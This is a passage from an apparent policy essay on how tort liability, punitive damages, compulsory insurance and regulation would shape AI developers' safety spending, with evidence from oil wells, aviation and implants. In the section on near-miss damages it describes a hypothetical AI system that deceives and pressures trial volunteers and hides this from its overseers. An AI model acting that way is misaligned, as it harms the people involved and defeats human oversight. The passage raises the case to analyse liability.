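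Shavell treats care as effort, like paying attention at the wheel, which doesn't reduce the money victims could claim, whereas testing does. Beard (1990) shows in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that when care costs money, a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that if an accident would take everything the firm has, a dollar spent on care would otherwise have gone to victims with probability *p*(*x*), the probability of an accident. The dollar therefore costs the firm only 1 − *p*(*x*), as if victims were subsidizing its precautions.

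When accidents are likely, this subsidy can be large. Suppose a firm with $80m has an 80% chance of causing $100m in harm, and can lower the chance to 60% by spending $22m. The precaution is wasteful because it averts only $20m of expected harm. But the firm expects to lose $64m without it and $56.8m with it (the $22m plus a 60% chance of losing the other $58m), so it spends the money. When accidents are rare, as in the invoice example, the subsidy hardly matters. It lowers the effective cost of verification from $2m to $1.98m, and the assets the firm needs before it will verify from $50m to $49.5m. Shavell's original result is therefore a good guide for the rare catastrophes that most worry people about AI.

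Miceli and Segerson show that a firm may spend so much on care that its remaining money would not cover a victim's legal costs, so nobody sues. They find that negligence produces the right level of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does, whether or not care costs money. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite result for care that costs money.

A firm that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its assets. Trout draws on work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who include those profits in what a firm stands to lose. If our firm has $40m in assets and expects future profits worth $30m today, a failure costs it $70m. Verification is then worth $2.8m to the firm, more than the $2m it costs, so the firm verifies. But a young company may fear running out of cash more than it fears a lawsuit. If paying for the tests raised its chance of closing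 by three percentage points, it would lose another $0.9m in expected future profits, bringing the total cost to $2.9m, more than verification is worth. A start-up with good prospects may therefore be more careful than its assets alone suggest, while one close to running out of cash may be less careful.

### What compulsory insurance would change

A firm that would not have to pay for most of a loss has little reason to insure against it. Full cover for the unverified system would cost our firm $5m, but its own exposure is only $2m. The other $3m would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Even if the firm verified the system, the tests and the lower premium would together cost $3m, which is still more than its exposure without cover. Shavell finds that a firm that cares only about its expected costs never buys cover while its assets are smaller than the harm, but that a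 firm that dislikes risk will buy it once its assets pass a certain level.

The law could require full cover as a condition of release. The table shows the firm's expected cost under strict liability for each kind of premium, leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit.

| | Firm skips verification | Firm verifies |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $40m in assets | $2m | $2.4m |
| Compulsory cover, risk-rated premium | $5m | $3m |
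| Compulsory cover, flat premium | $5m | $7m |

A risk-rated premium charges a firm every year for a loss it could never have paid for after the event, which gives the firm the same incentive to reduce risk as a rich firm has.

Insurers charge a flat premium of $5m because they expect buyers to skip the tests. Our firm would have skipped them even without insurance, but an uninsured firm with $60m in assets would have run them, because verification would have saved it $2.4m. Compulsory cover at a flat premium therefore makes the $60m firm less careful. Shavell proves more generally that a fully insured firm takes no care if insurers cannot observe how careful it is.

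A flat premium still does some good. A firm that must pay $5m before releasing a product will drop any product that brings in less, including the $2.5m release that looked profitable when others bore most of the harm. Compulsory cover can therefore reduce the number of risky products while making each one that is still released more dangerous.

The alternative is to let only firms with enough assets take part. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the two rules. In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, whatever care people take. The expected harm is 10, so only people who gain more than 10 should take part. Some people gain 5 and others 15. To deter those who gain 5, the minimum asset requirement must be 50, because they would then expect to pay 5 in damages, which equals their gain. But this requirement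 also excludes people who gain 15 and own less than 50. Compulsory insurance costs everyone 10, which deters those who gain 5 and admits anyone who gains 15 and can afford the premium.

Insurance works less well in Shavell's second example, where care affects the risk but insurers cannot observe it. A precaution costing 2.49 lowers the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. For someone with 50 to lose, it reduces the expected loss by 2.5, slightly more than it costs. If that person must first pay a premium of 1, they have only 49 left to lose, so the reduction falls to 2.45 and the precaution is no longer worth taking. The premium weakens the incentive to take care even though the policy covers none of the person's own loss.

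Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum asset requirement if insurers can observe care, and that either may be better if they cannot. He also finds that both rules tend to do harm when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, who already consider the risk when deciding what to buy. The case for requiring AI firms to buy insurance is therefore strongest for third-party harm, provided insurers can tell a verified system from an unverified one.

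No insurance rule can make up for weak liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so its premium reflects the same *q* that the firm faces. If *q* is 0.3, verification lowers the fair premium from $1.5m to $0.3m, and the firm won't spend $2m on verification to save $1.2m. Weil and Arnold make this objection to the idea that a state could get firms to bear their costs just by encouraging insurance.

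### What a court has to find out

Negligence gives firms with few assets a stronger incentive, but only if courts can recognize careful firms. Let *f* be the chance that a court finds the firm careless after a failure if it skipped verification, and *g* the chance that it does so if the firm verified. In millions of dollars, verification reduces expected damages from 5*f* to *g*, so it is worth its cost if

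5*f* − *g* > 2.

Verification is worth $5m to the firm if the court always holds careless firms liable (*f* = 1) and never holds careful ones liable (*g* = 0). Under strict liability, where both equal 1, it is worth $4m. If the court holds half of all firms liable at random, verification is worth $2m, exactly its cost. If the court never holds a careful firm liable but identifies only three in ten careless firms, verification is worth $1.5m, so the firm skips the tests.

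Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts will overlook a lot because they ask narrow questions. If he ran someone over in his SUV, the court would ask whether he was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects the same in AI cases. If a developer runs all the standard tests and someone then gets around the model's safeguards to carry out a huge internet scam, the developer will probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. A court would be unlikely to consider whether it was reasonable to release a system that nobody understood well.

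Under strict liability, the court still has to establish that the system caused the harm, but it doesn't have to judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The developer makes that judgment, and it knows far more about its precautions than a judge or jury does. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for some kinds of risk, partly to make firms less afraid of investigating their own systems. Some of that fear would remain, since internal records could still help a victim prove what caused the harm.

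The two rules differ most over precautions that do not yet exist. Suppose our firm plans ten releases and runs the standard tests on each. The remaining 1% chance of failure means $1m of expected harm per release, or $10m in total. For $3m the firm could start a research project with an even chance of finding a way to remove that risk, which would reduce expected harm by $5m. Under strict liability the firm would have to pay for that harm, so it starts the project. Under negligence it gains nothing from the project, because running the standard tests already protects it from liability, and no court would call it careless for failing to use a method that nobody had discovered. Success could even make the firm worse off if courts later expected every firm to use the new method.

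This is the best argument for strict liability in a young field where standard precautions may not be good enough. But it applies only to harm from the firm's own products. Weil accepts that liability won't make firms pay for research that mostly benefits others, and he suggests funding that research with prizes and subsidies.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also proposes using subsidies to answer the strongest objection to strict liability, that it can block products that benefit people who don't pay the developer. The release in the earlier example was worth $2.5m to the firm and another $2m to other people. A $2m subsidy would turn the firm's $0.5m loss into a $1.5m profit while preserving its full incentive to verify. Excusing the firm from damages would be a worse way to help it, because firms that do the most harm would benefit most. The proposal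 is sound as long as the government can identify the products that benefit outsiders and estimate by how much. If it can't, negligence provides a rough subsidy without requiring that estimate.

Whether negligence or strict liability works better depends on the defendant. Negligence gives the stronger incentive to a deployer with modest assets and a product that the industry knows how to test. It puts little pressure on a wealthy developer whose system no one can test properly, whereas strict liability gives that developer a reason to look for better testing methods or delay deployment.

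### Damages for near misses

Strict liability still leaves out losses so large that no court could collect the damages. The award might bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, or the disaster might stop the courts from working. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He argues that once a harm is big enough to bankrupt the developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets bigger.

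Weil proposes charging for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous drug might struggle to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the staff who oversee it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and with a more ambitious goal or better timing it could have done far more damage. Under Weil's proposal, the court would award the usual compensation of $10m, plus punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for the catastrophe that did not happen. If deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $2bn, so each participant would receive an extra $20m.

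Weil's aim, as he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for firms to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. For that, the award must also allow for the chance that no revealing accident ever happens. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is $100m in expected harm. It also has a 1% chance of a smaller accident that exposes the same fault. To load the whole $100m onto that accident, the court must award

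$100m ÷ 0.01 = $10bn.

By the same reasoning, the $2bn award in the clinical trial would match the risk only if every such deployment ended in a lawsuit. If one in a hundred did, the award would have to be $200bn.

In principle, the $10bn award gives the developer the right incentive. A precaution that halves the chance of both the small accident and the catastrophe cuts the developer's expected bill from $100m to $50m, and halves the expected harm too. But suppose the developer finds a way to prevent nine in ten of the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. If courts still award $10bn for each remaining small accident, the developer's expected bill falls by $90m, although the public is no safer from the catastrophe.

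Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He replies that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a firm gains most by preventing accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. This is the right correction, but it requires a court to know how a precaution against the accident would have affected the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

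Weil also acknowledges legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In his example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. He replies that state courts can change these rules and that legislatures could do so faster. He also points out that any policy to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A jury would make that estimate after a system's failure had revealed something about the danger, whereas a regulator would have to make it earlier and with less evidence.

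That reply is only partly convincing. Weil himself says that the expectation of liability shapes a firm's decisions, and the developer must decide before the accident. It has to guess both the risk and the number a future jury will settle on.

A firm with less than $10bn in assets and insurance also won't be deterred by the full amount. If it has $2bn, it expects to pay $20m for a risk with an expected harm of $100m. Weil's proposal to use punitive damages depends on how many warning accidents happen for each catastrophe. By his figures, a ratio of 1,000 to one lets the damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, while ten to one is unlikely to be enough for the most extreme risks. He admits that the proposal works badly if warnings are rare, and that the government might then have to approve systems before their release, as it does with drugs.

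Weil would also make developers carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy its model. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil on a plan that combined strict liability, punitive damages and this insurance requirement. The insurance requirement makes the plan less dependent on courts, because the insurer decides in advance who may release a model. It also requires regulators to estimate the most harm each system is likely to do.

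Critics worry that such liability would stop useful work. Weil answers that it holds back only systems whose expected harm is close to or greater than their benefits, and that society should want developers to hesitate over those. This is true if juries estimate the risk roughly correctly. Suppose the real chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, which makes the expected harm $10m, but developers expect juries to put the chance at one in 10,000. Developers would then face expected liability of $100m and would abandon a model worth $50m to its users. Regulators can make the same mistake, as Weil says. A regulator who overestimates the danger and bans the model does as much damage, but one who requires $2m of tests instead wastes at most $2m.

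### When insurers reduce harm

Weil's plan relies on insurers being more cautious than developers, and Trout sets out when they would be. He says insurance has a net regulatory effect, meaning that it reduces harm overall, only if insurers' pricing, monitoring and research outweigh the moral hazard created by their cover.

In the example, the effect of insurance depends on how strong the firm's incentive to verify was without it. Let *r* be the share of any fall in expected losses that the insurer passes on in a lower premium. With full cover, verification saves the firm *r* × $4m. The firm with $40m in assets had an incentive of $1.6m without insurance, so insurance strengthens its incentive once *r* exceeds 0.4 and makes it verify once *r* exceeds 0.5. A firm that could pay the whole $100m already had an incentive of $4m. Insurance can at best preserve that incentive, and will weaken it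 if the insurer misses any of the fall in expected losses.

Trout starts with what keeps firms from taking enough care, such as limited assets, costly research that rivals can copy, overconfident founders or the hope of a government rescue. These obstacles determine how much insurers could improve firms' care. Whether insurers achieve that improvement depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. He finds the greatest potential for improvement where the risk is catastrophic harm to third parties.

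Insurers can also encourage verification without changing premiums. If research paid for by an insurer cut the cost of verification from $2m to $1.5m, our firm would verify even if it were uninsured, because verification is worth $1.6m to it. However, Trout collects complaints that insurers underprice risks to win business, reward superficial compliance and help customers hide information that could be used against them in court. Insurance also does not affect deliberate harm, since nobody can insure against the consequences of their own intentional attack.

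For the largest AI developers, Trout recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, sold by a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut and keeps the benefit of its own safety research. He would bar pure captives, which companies set up to insure themselves. A captive leaves the loss with the company that couldn't pay it. He also prefers rules that make a firm liable regardless of fault, because they leave less room for legal argument.

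Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from such a requirement, though he reports that it did not fund the research. His framework doesn't depend on trusting him, since it also predicts where insurance will make things worse. It is weakest on catastrophes, where insurance has the most potential and Trout most wants *r* in the example to rise. *r* is also hardest to raise there, because catastrophes are so rare that insurers have almost no claims on which to base a price. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may find such risks impossible to insure.

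### The case for putting regulation first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law for the most advanced AI if they had to pick one. Damages cannot deter a company from causing harm beyond what it can pay, and they do little about harm that the law does not compensate or that is spread thinly over many people and places. A rule that requires a firm to verify before release works whatever the values of *q* and *y*, so our $40m firm would have to run the tests even though it would gain only $1.6m from them.

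Liability also relies on each developer's judgment of its risk. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous systems, each with a 5% chance of causing the $100m failure, and estimate that chance at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Verification removes four-fifths of the risk, so a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will verify only if it puts the chance above 2.5%. Although the average estimate is correct, the developer that estimates 1% skips the tests and releases first. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, the tendency of the bidder who most overvalues something to win the auction. A rule requiring all five developers to verify their systems prevents this problem.

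Weil again proposes compulsory insurance, so that the estimate would be made by an insurer who will have to pay if it is too low. But if several insurers compete, the developer can choose the one with the lowest estimate, and the same problem arises. A single insurer of the kind Trout proposes would avoid that, but one company would then have a regulator's power.

Weil's main objection to regulation is that nobody knows what the rules should require. Regulators know less about advanced AI than the companies do, and he argues that no set of rules could guarantee the safety of ever more capable systems, short of a worldwide ban on systems above a certain capability level. Some rules would be too strict and others too lax. Firms would mostly follow the rules that are clearly worth their cost anyway if they expected to pay for the harm they cause. This doesn't hold for firms that can't pay. Shavell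 adds that a safety rule makes a firm take care but doesn't charge it for the harm that remains, so the firm will still release systems too often.

The strength of each side's case depends on whether good precautions are already known. The tests for the invoice agent exist, they cost $2m, and an inspector can check whether the firm ran them, so a rule is cheaper and more reliable than a lawsuit. When nobody can yet measure a system's dangers, an inspector has little to check, and strict liability gives a developer with a great deal to lose a better reason to find the missing precautions.

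Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep liability even under good regulation, because it can adapt to new technology case by case and because an industry can influence one agency more easily than many courts. Liability also gives firms a reason to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of laws that would shield developers from lawsuits if they followed official safety rules, because this would weaken that incentive while so little is known about AI safety. Weil and Arnold agree, and object most to granting protection in return for light duties such as publishing information or paying for an outside evaluation.

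## What liability changed in other industries

The models predict the direction of liability's effect on a firm's conduct, but not its size. Economists have measured the effect in industries where a statute or court ruling changed who pays for accidents. They compare conduct before and after the change, preferably against firms or products that the change did not affect.

### Texas producers who could no longer walk away

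The best field evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from Texas oil and gas. A disused well can leak methane or pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the typical cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. A small producer could escape this cost by going bankrupt and leaving the state with an "orphan" well. Texas asked producers for financial security but accepted cheap substitutes. For example, a producer with an acceptable environmental record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, according to the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for the Texas House of Representatives.

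In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or similar security. Under a bond, an outside company promises to pay up to a set amount if the producer does not. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the premium depends on the producer's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record. The law made it harder for producers to escape liability through bankruptcy, the problem that the judgment-proof model describes.

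Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's staggered introduction of the rule. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003, in months assigned by the regulator. In any given month of that period, some producers had bonds while similar producers did not yet need them, and all faced the same oil price.

About 16% of producers left the industry in the changeover year, compared with the roughly 10% Boomhower would have expected. The table shows his estimates of the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left in each twelve-month period starting in March.

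| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Four in five Texas producers had annual revenue below about $1.05m, while the largest took in more than $2bn. These smaller producers also cut their output by about 5% once they had to post a bond.

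Boomhower concludes that most of the oil and gas production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases passed to another operator in the changeover year, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. For their best leases, the share was 12.8%, compared with 3.9%. The production that stopped was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

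Pollution fell substantially after the changeover. Departing firms left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65% for all firms and by 76% for the smallest four-fifths. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% overall and by a third among the smaller firms. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

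The blowout figure is the weakest of these. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared statewide totals before and after June 2001, nine months before any producer needed a bond. Producers may have started improving their records early to get a lower premium, but something else could have changed that summer. He found that the other rules the regulator adopted in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. When he used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 51%, with an error range of about 5% to almost 100%.

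The fall in orphan wells is better supported, though it doesn't show that individual firms became more careful. Firms that quit during the changeover without posting a bond are counted in the earlier period, so the later figures cover only the firms that stayed. The American Economic Association also notes that the producers with the worst records left. It makes little difference to the public whether a bad operator reforms or leaves, but a regulator who wants small firms to stay and improve should expect to lose some of them. Some of those firms may be worth keeping, because the price of a bond includes the issuer's cost of investigating the buyer on top of the expected losses.

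A bond also covers costs only up to its amount. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states it studied, the required bond was less than the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

### Handing the danger to a smaller firm

A wealthy firm can reduce its liability by giving dangerous work to a firm with few assets, even though this does not reduce the danger. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of Kepone, a pesticide, to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and both companies were illegally discharging the chemical into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8m. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

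Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that injure workers many years after exposure, such as carcinogens. The delay gives a firm time to move the work elsewhere or close down before anyone sues. They tracked the number of small firms entering each industry between 1967 and 1980, and linked the change in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. The main weakness is that they observed new firms but not the reasons for starting them, which may have been to avoid liability or simply to fill a gap in the market.

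Most American states have laws that make polluters clean up contaminated sites, some under strict liability and others only for negligence. The number of states with strict liability grew from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills reported to the EPA in those years, adjusting for how much manufacturing each state had. In their earlier work, states that adopted strict liability had more spills than similar states before adopting it, and continued to have more afterwards.

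States with serious spills are more likely to adopt strict liability, so a link between the two does not show that strict liability causes spills. When Alberini and Austin modelled each state's choice of law as well as its spills, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that large firms were spinning off risky processes or delegating them to smaller firms. But the beneficial effect appears only in the model that accounts for why states chose their laws, so it depends on that account being right. The data are also state totals, which cannot show work moving from one company to another.

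In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some lower courts already applied a similar rule, so the ruling changed the law only in the parts of the country where courts had been stricter on parents. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries in the two areas and found that toxic emissions rose by 5–9% where parents gained protection. Production did not change, but the subsidiaries seem to have spent less on equipment that reduces pollution. Akey and Appel trace the increase in emissions to the less solvent subsidiaries. Their comparison assumes that emissions in the two areas would have moved together without the ruling.

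An increase of 5–9% is modest for a change that let some parent companies avoid the whole cleanup bill. Regulators still limited the subsidiaries' emissions, and the subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose. The effect could be larger in an industry with neither restraint.

Firms can also sell the liability along with the asset. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked American oil and gas wells as they changed owners. Wells that earn little are especially likely to be transferred, and to go to firms with lower revenue. After the transfer, they produce about as much as similar wells that kept the same owner, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Texas had moved wells away from such firms by requiring bonds, so whether wells go to poorer firms seems to depend on whether those firms have to prove they can pay.

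### When customers cannot sue

Liability can also make other people less careful. If a manufacturer compensates the owner of a crashed plane, the owner has less to lose by flying in bad weather. Court-ordered compensation creates moral hazard here, as insurance does. The effect is hard to measure because a change in liability normally affects how careful manufacturers and owners are at the same time, in opposite directions.

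General aviation is civil flying outside the airlines, mostly in small planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was more than 18 years old. A maker can do little to change a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly it.

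Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Controlling for age, model and year of manufacture, they compared planes that the Act had exempted from liability suits with planes it had not. The annual chance of an accident fell by about 11% with the exemption, from 0.74% to 0.66%. The fall was almost the same when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the Act had passed. When they reran the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives a larger fall of about 13.6% for the published version of the paper.

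Owners who could no longer sue flew their planes less and cut their night flying by about two-thirds. They were also more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts. Helland and Tabarrok inferred some of this from planes that had crashed, which are not a representative sample of all planes. To reduce the bias, they looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone.

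By their estimate, the Act prevented roughly 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year. This is good evidence that liability can make customers careless, but it does not show that makers should be free of liability. The study holds makers' precautions fixed, so it cannot test whether a manufacturer builds less durable planes when it knows its liability will end after 18 years. Part of the safety gain also comes from people flying less, and the flights they gave up had value. The most direct comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, gives a fall of about 15% but is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

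Military hospitals provide a test of what happens when people with little control over a risk cannot sue. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue for negligent treatment in these hospitals, but family members treated there can, and anyone can sue a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups and also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients to go elsewhere. When patients could not sue, spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower, and their outcomes were not measurably worse. Some of what doctors do under the threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to protect the doctor more than the patient.

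Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Military doctors work for the government, which pays any damages, so they probably worry less about lawsuits than civilian doctors do. Rare injuries could also have become more common without showing up in the averages.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that liability for widely sold products may not be worth its cost if it does little to improve safety. Sellers of such products already have to worry about regulators and their reputations, and it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to deliver a dollar to a victim. The studies they could find, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, showed no evidence that lawsuits had reduced accidents.

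The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell expected too much of markets and regulators and too little of lawsuits, which also give an injured person a way to hold the wrongdoer to account. They also objected that a few inconclusive studies do not show that liability has no effect. Polinsky and Shavell answered that scepticism is justified when a system costs this much and nobody has demonstrated its benefit.

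Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about who has to prove what. The sceptics' case is strong for a familiar product whose buyers can learn how safe it is, but it does not apply to people who bought nothing from the company, such as the neighbours of a Texas oil well.

### Products that nobody made

When liability keeps a useful product off the market, the loss is hard to see. A patient injured by a faulty implant can sue, and her injury will appear in court records. The absence of an implant that was never developed may shorten more lives, but nobody sues over it, so the loss doesn't appear in court records or accident counts.

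American makers of small planes came close to disappearing. Before 1994 they could be sued over any plane they had ever built. The three largest had been in business since 1927 or 1932, and the average plane in use was over 24 years old. Helland and Tabarrok cite a finding that about a third of accidents ended in litigation, and a government report's figure of 900 lawsuits a year for a typical manufacturer in the early 1980s. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes over liability concerns, and Piper went bankrupt. All three were making them again soon after a 1994 Act limited this liability, and the typical number of lawsuits had dropped to 80 a year by 2001. The timing suggests that the Act helped, though demand for small planes depends on more than the law.

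In this case, holding manufacturers liable for old planes did more harm than good. It could no longer improve the design of those planes, but it raised the cost of staying in business and selling newer ones. It also made the owners of old planes less careful.

Suppliers may leave even sooner than makers, because they earn less from each sale. In the early 1990s, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont and other large chemical companies then restricted sales of their materials to makers of permanent implants. These sales were a tiny part of their revenue and weren't worth the risk of years in court, even if the companies expected to win.

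*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of implants fell sharply after the lawsuits relative to patenting of other medical devices. The suppliers' patenting of new polymers did not change significantly, because they had many other customers. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions, and this was a single episode, but it shows that one firm's fear of lawsuits can reduce innovation at other firms in the supply chain. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials from liability if they had delivered what the manufacturer ordered, but left the manufacturer liable.

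*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared the liability costs of American manufacturers with their spending on research. Firms with higher liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products, except where the costs were very high, when they did less of both. At the average level, liability increased the intensity of research by about 15%. The increase was greater for research on products than on production methods, which makes sense if firms were trying to remove design faults that could make them liable.

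It is hard to be sure whether liability led to more research, because complicated products may both need more research and attract more lawsuits, whatever the law. Trout takes the study as evidence that the effect of liability on innovation can reverse as liability grows. If so, neither the aviation case nor the average manufacturer is a sound basis for arguing for or against liability in general. In both aviation and implants, the potential liability was large compared with what the product earned, and the firm had no remaining precaution that would have reduced it much.

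### Liability rules in the laboratory

Legislatures choose liability rules for reasons that may also affect accidents, so the effect of a rule can be hard to isolate. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the rule and can observe every precaution. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier, Attanasi and Hiriart (2014) had participants play firms that could pay to reduce the risk of an accident harming third parties. Some played with no liability, some under negligence and some under strict liability. The experimenters also varied whether the firm could afford to compensate its victims in full.

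In the experiment, negligence and strict liability worked equally well, and both led to more precautions than no liability. But liability made much less difference than theory predicted, mainly because many participants paid for safety when they had no financial reason to. Firms that could not cover the whole loss took about as much care as those that could. This does not contradict the results from Texas, because the theory predicted no difference for the amounts used in the experiment.

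Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) tested in *Laws and Norms* whether liability rules still affect behavior when enforcement is weak. Participants could take actions that benefited them but might impose losses on strangers. They played under no law, strict liability or negligence, with penalties that were either certain or too unlikely to deter a selfish player. Liability made people more considerate, and strict liability appeared to do so more than negligence. People seem to treat a legal duty partly as information about how they ought to behave.

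Both experiments offer encouraging evidence about individuals but weaker evidence about companies. Participants gave up only a small sum, in one session, in front of an experimenter, while the manager of a software company may have to delay a product launch and justify it to investors. The parent companies that gained liability protection in 1998 had larger sums at stake, and their subsidiaries polluted more.

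### From wells and aircraft to software

The practice of handing risks to poorer firms should carry over easily to AI. Moving Kepone production required a factory, but a company can set up a subsidiary to run an AI agent with little more than a contract and an account. A wealthy developer could also leave the riskiest uses to small deployers. The Texas results suggest requiring proof of ability to pay from deployers as well as developers.

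Bearing the losses from their own AI agents should make businesses more cautious, as it did aircraft owners, who gave up flying at night. A business that uses an invoice agent, for example, would have a reason to lower the payment cap or keep a person in charge of unusual invoices. This is a reason not to make developers pay for every loss their business customers suffer, but it doesn't apply to losses suffered by third parties, who have no control over the agent.

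Frequent updates weaken the argument for ending liability after a fixed time. The 18-year limit did little to make old planes less safe because their makers could no longer do much about them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair every customer's version at once, so it should stay liable for as long as it keeps that control. Old planes are a closer comparison for a model that the developer has published for others to download, because someone may run a ten-year-old copy that the developer cannot repair.

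Updates also make accident records less useful for predicting risk. A Texas insurer could look at a producer's record and expect the same wells to perform much the same next year. If an AI developer replaces its model every month, a two-year record without accidents is mostly evidence about systems no longer in use. The record may still indicate how carefully the developer tests, but not whether the newest version is safe.

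Because software costs nothing to copy, a small firm can do enormous harm. Small producers in Texas mostly operated leases with low output and could abandon only the wells they had, but a company of ten people can put the same faulty agent into a hundred thousand businesses. A bond based on that company's staff or revenue would be far too small to cover the possible harm, and the company might be unable to buy one that was large enough.

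Testing software costs no more for a million copies than for one, so even modest damages per copy can justify a great deal of testing. But liability encourages testing in this way only while each copy earns more than it is likely to cost in claims. A developer that gives its software away, or earns a few cents from each medical use of a general model, is in much the same position as the suppliers of implant materials. It may forbid medical uses, and the hospitals that would have benefited have no obvious way to make it reconsider.

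The hardest difference to account for is that AI failures can happen everywhere at once. The field studies rely on accidents common enough to count, such as the 1,778 that Helland and Tabarrok recorded for 1993. Aircraft crashes and well leaks mostly happen one at a time, so simultaneous failures were not a concern when Texas production moved to larger firms with better records. If liability moved the users of many small AI models to two or three large ones, the average model might be safer, but a fault in any one of them would reach far more people on the same day.

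## What insurers changed in cybersecurity, nuclear power and other fields

In Texas, bond issuers checked a producer's safety record before promising to pay its bills. American law professors have long disagreed about whether insurers in general make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers can regulate safety, in some fields better than the government does. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied ten years later that insurers seldom reduce harm below what it would be without them.

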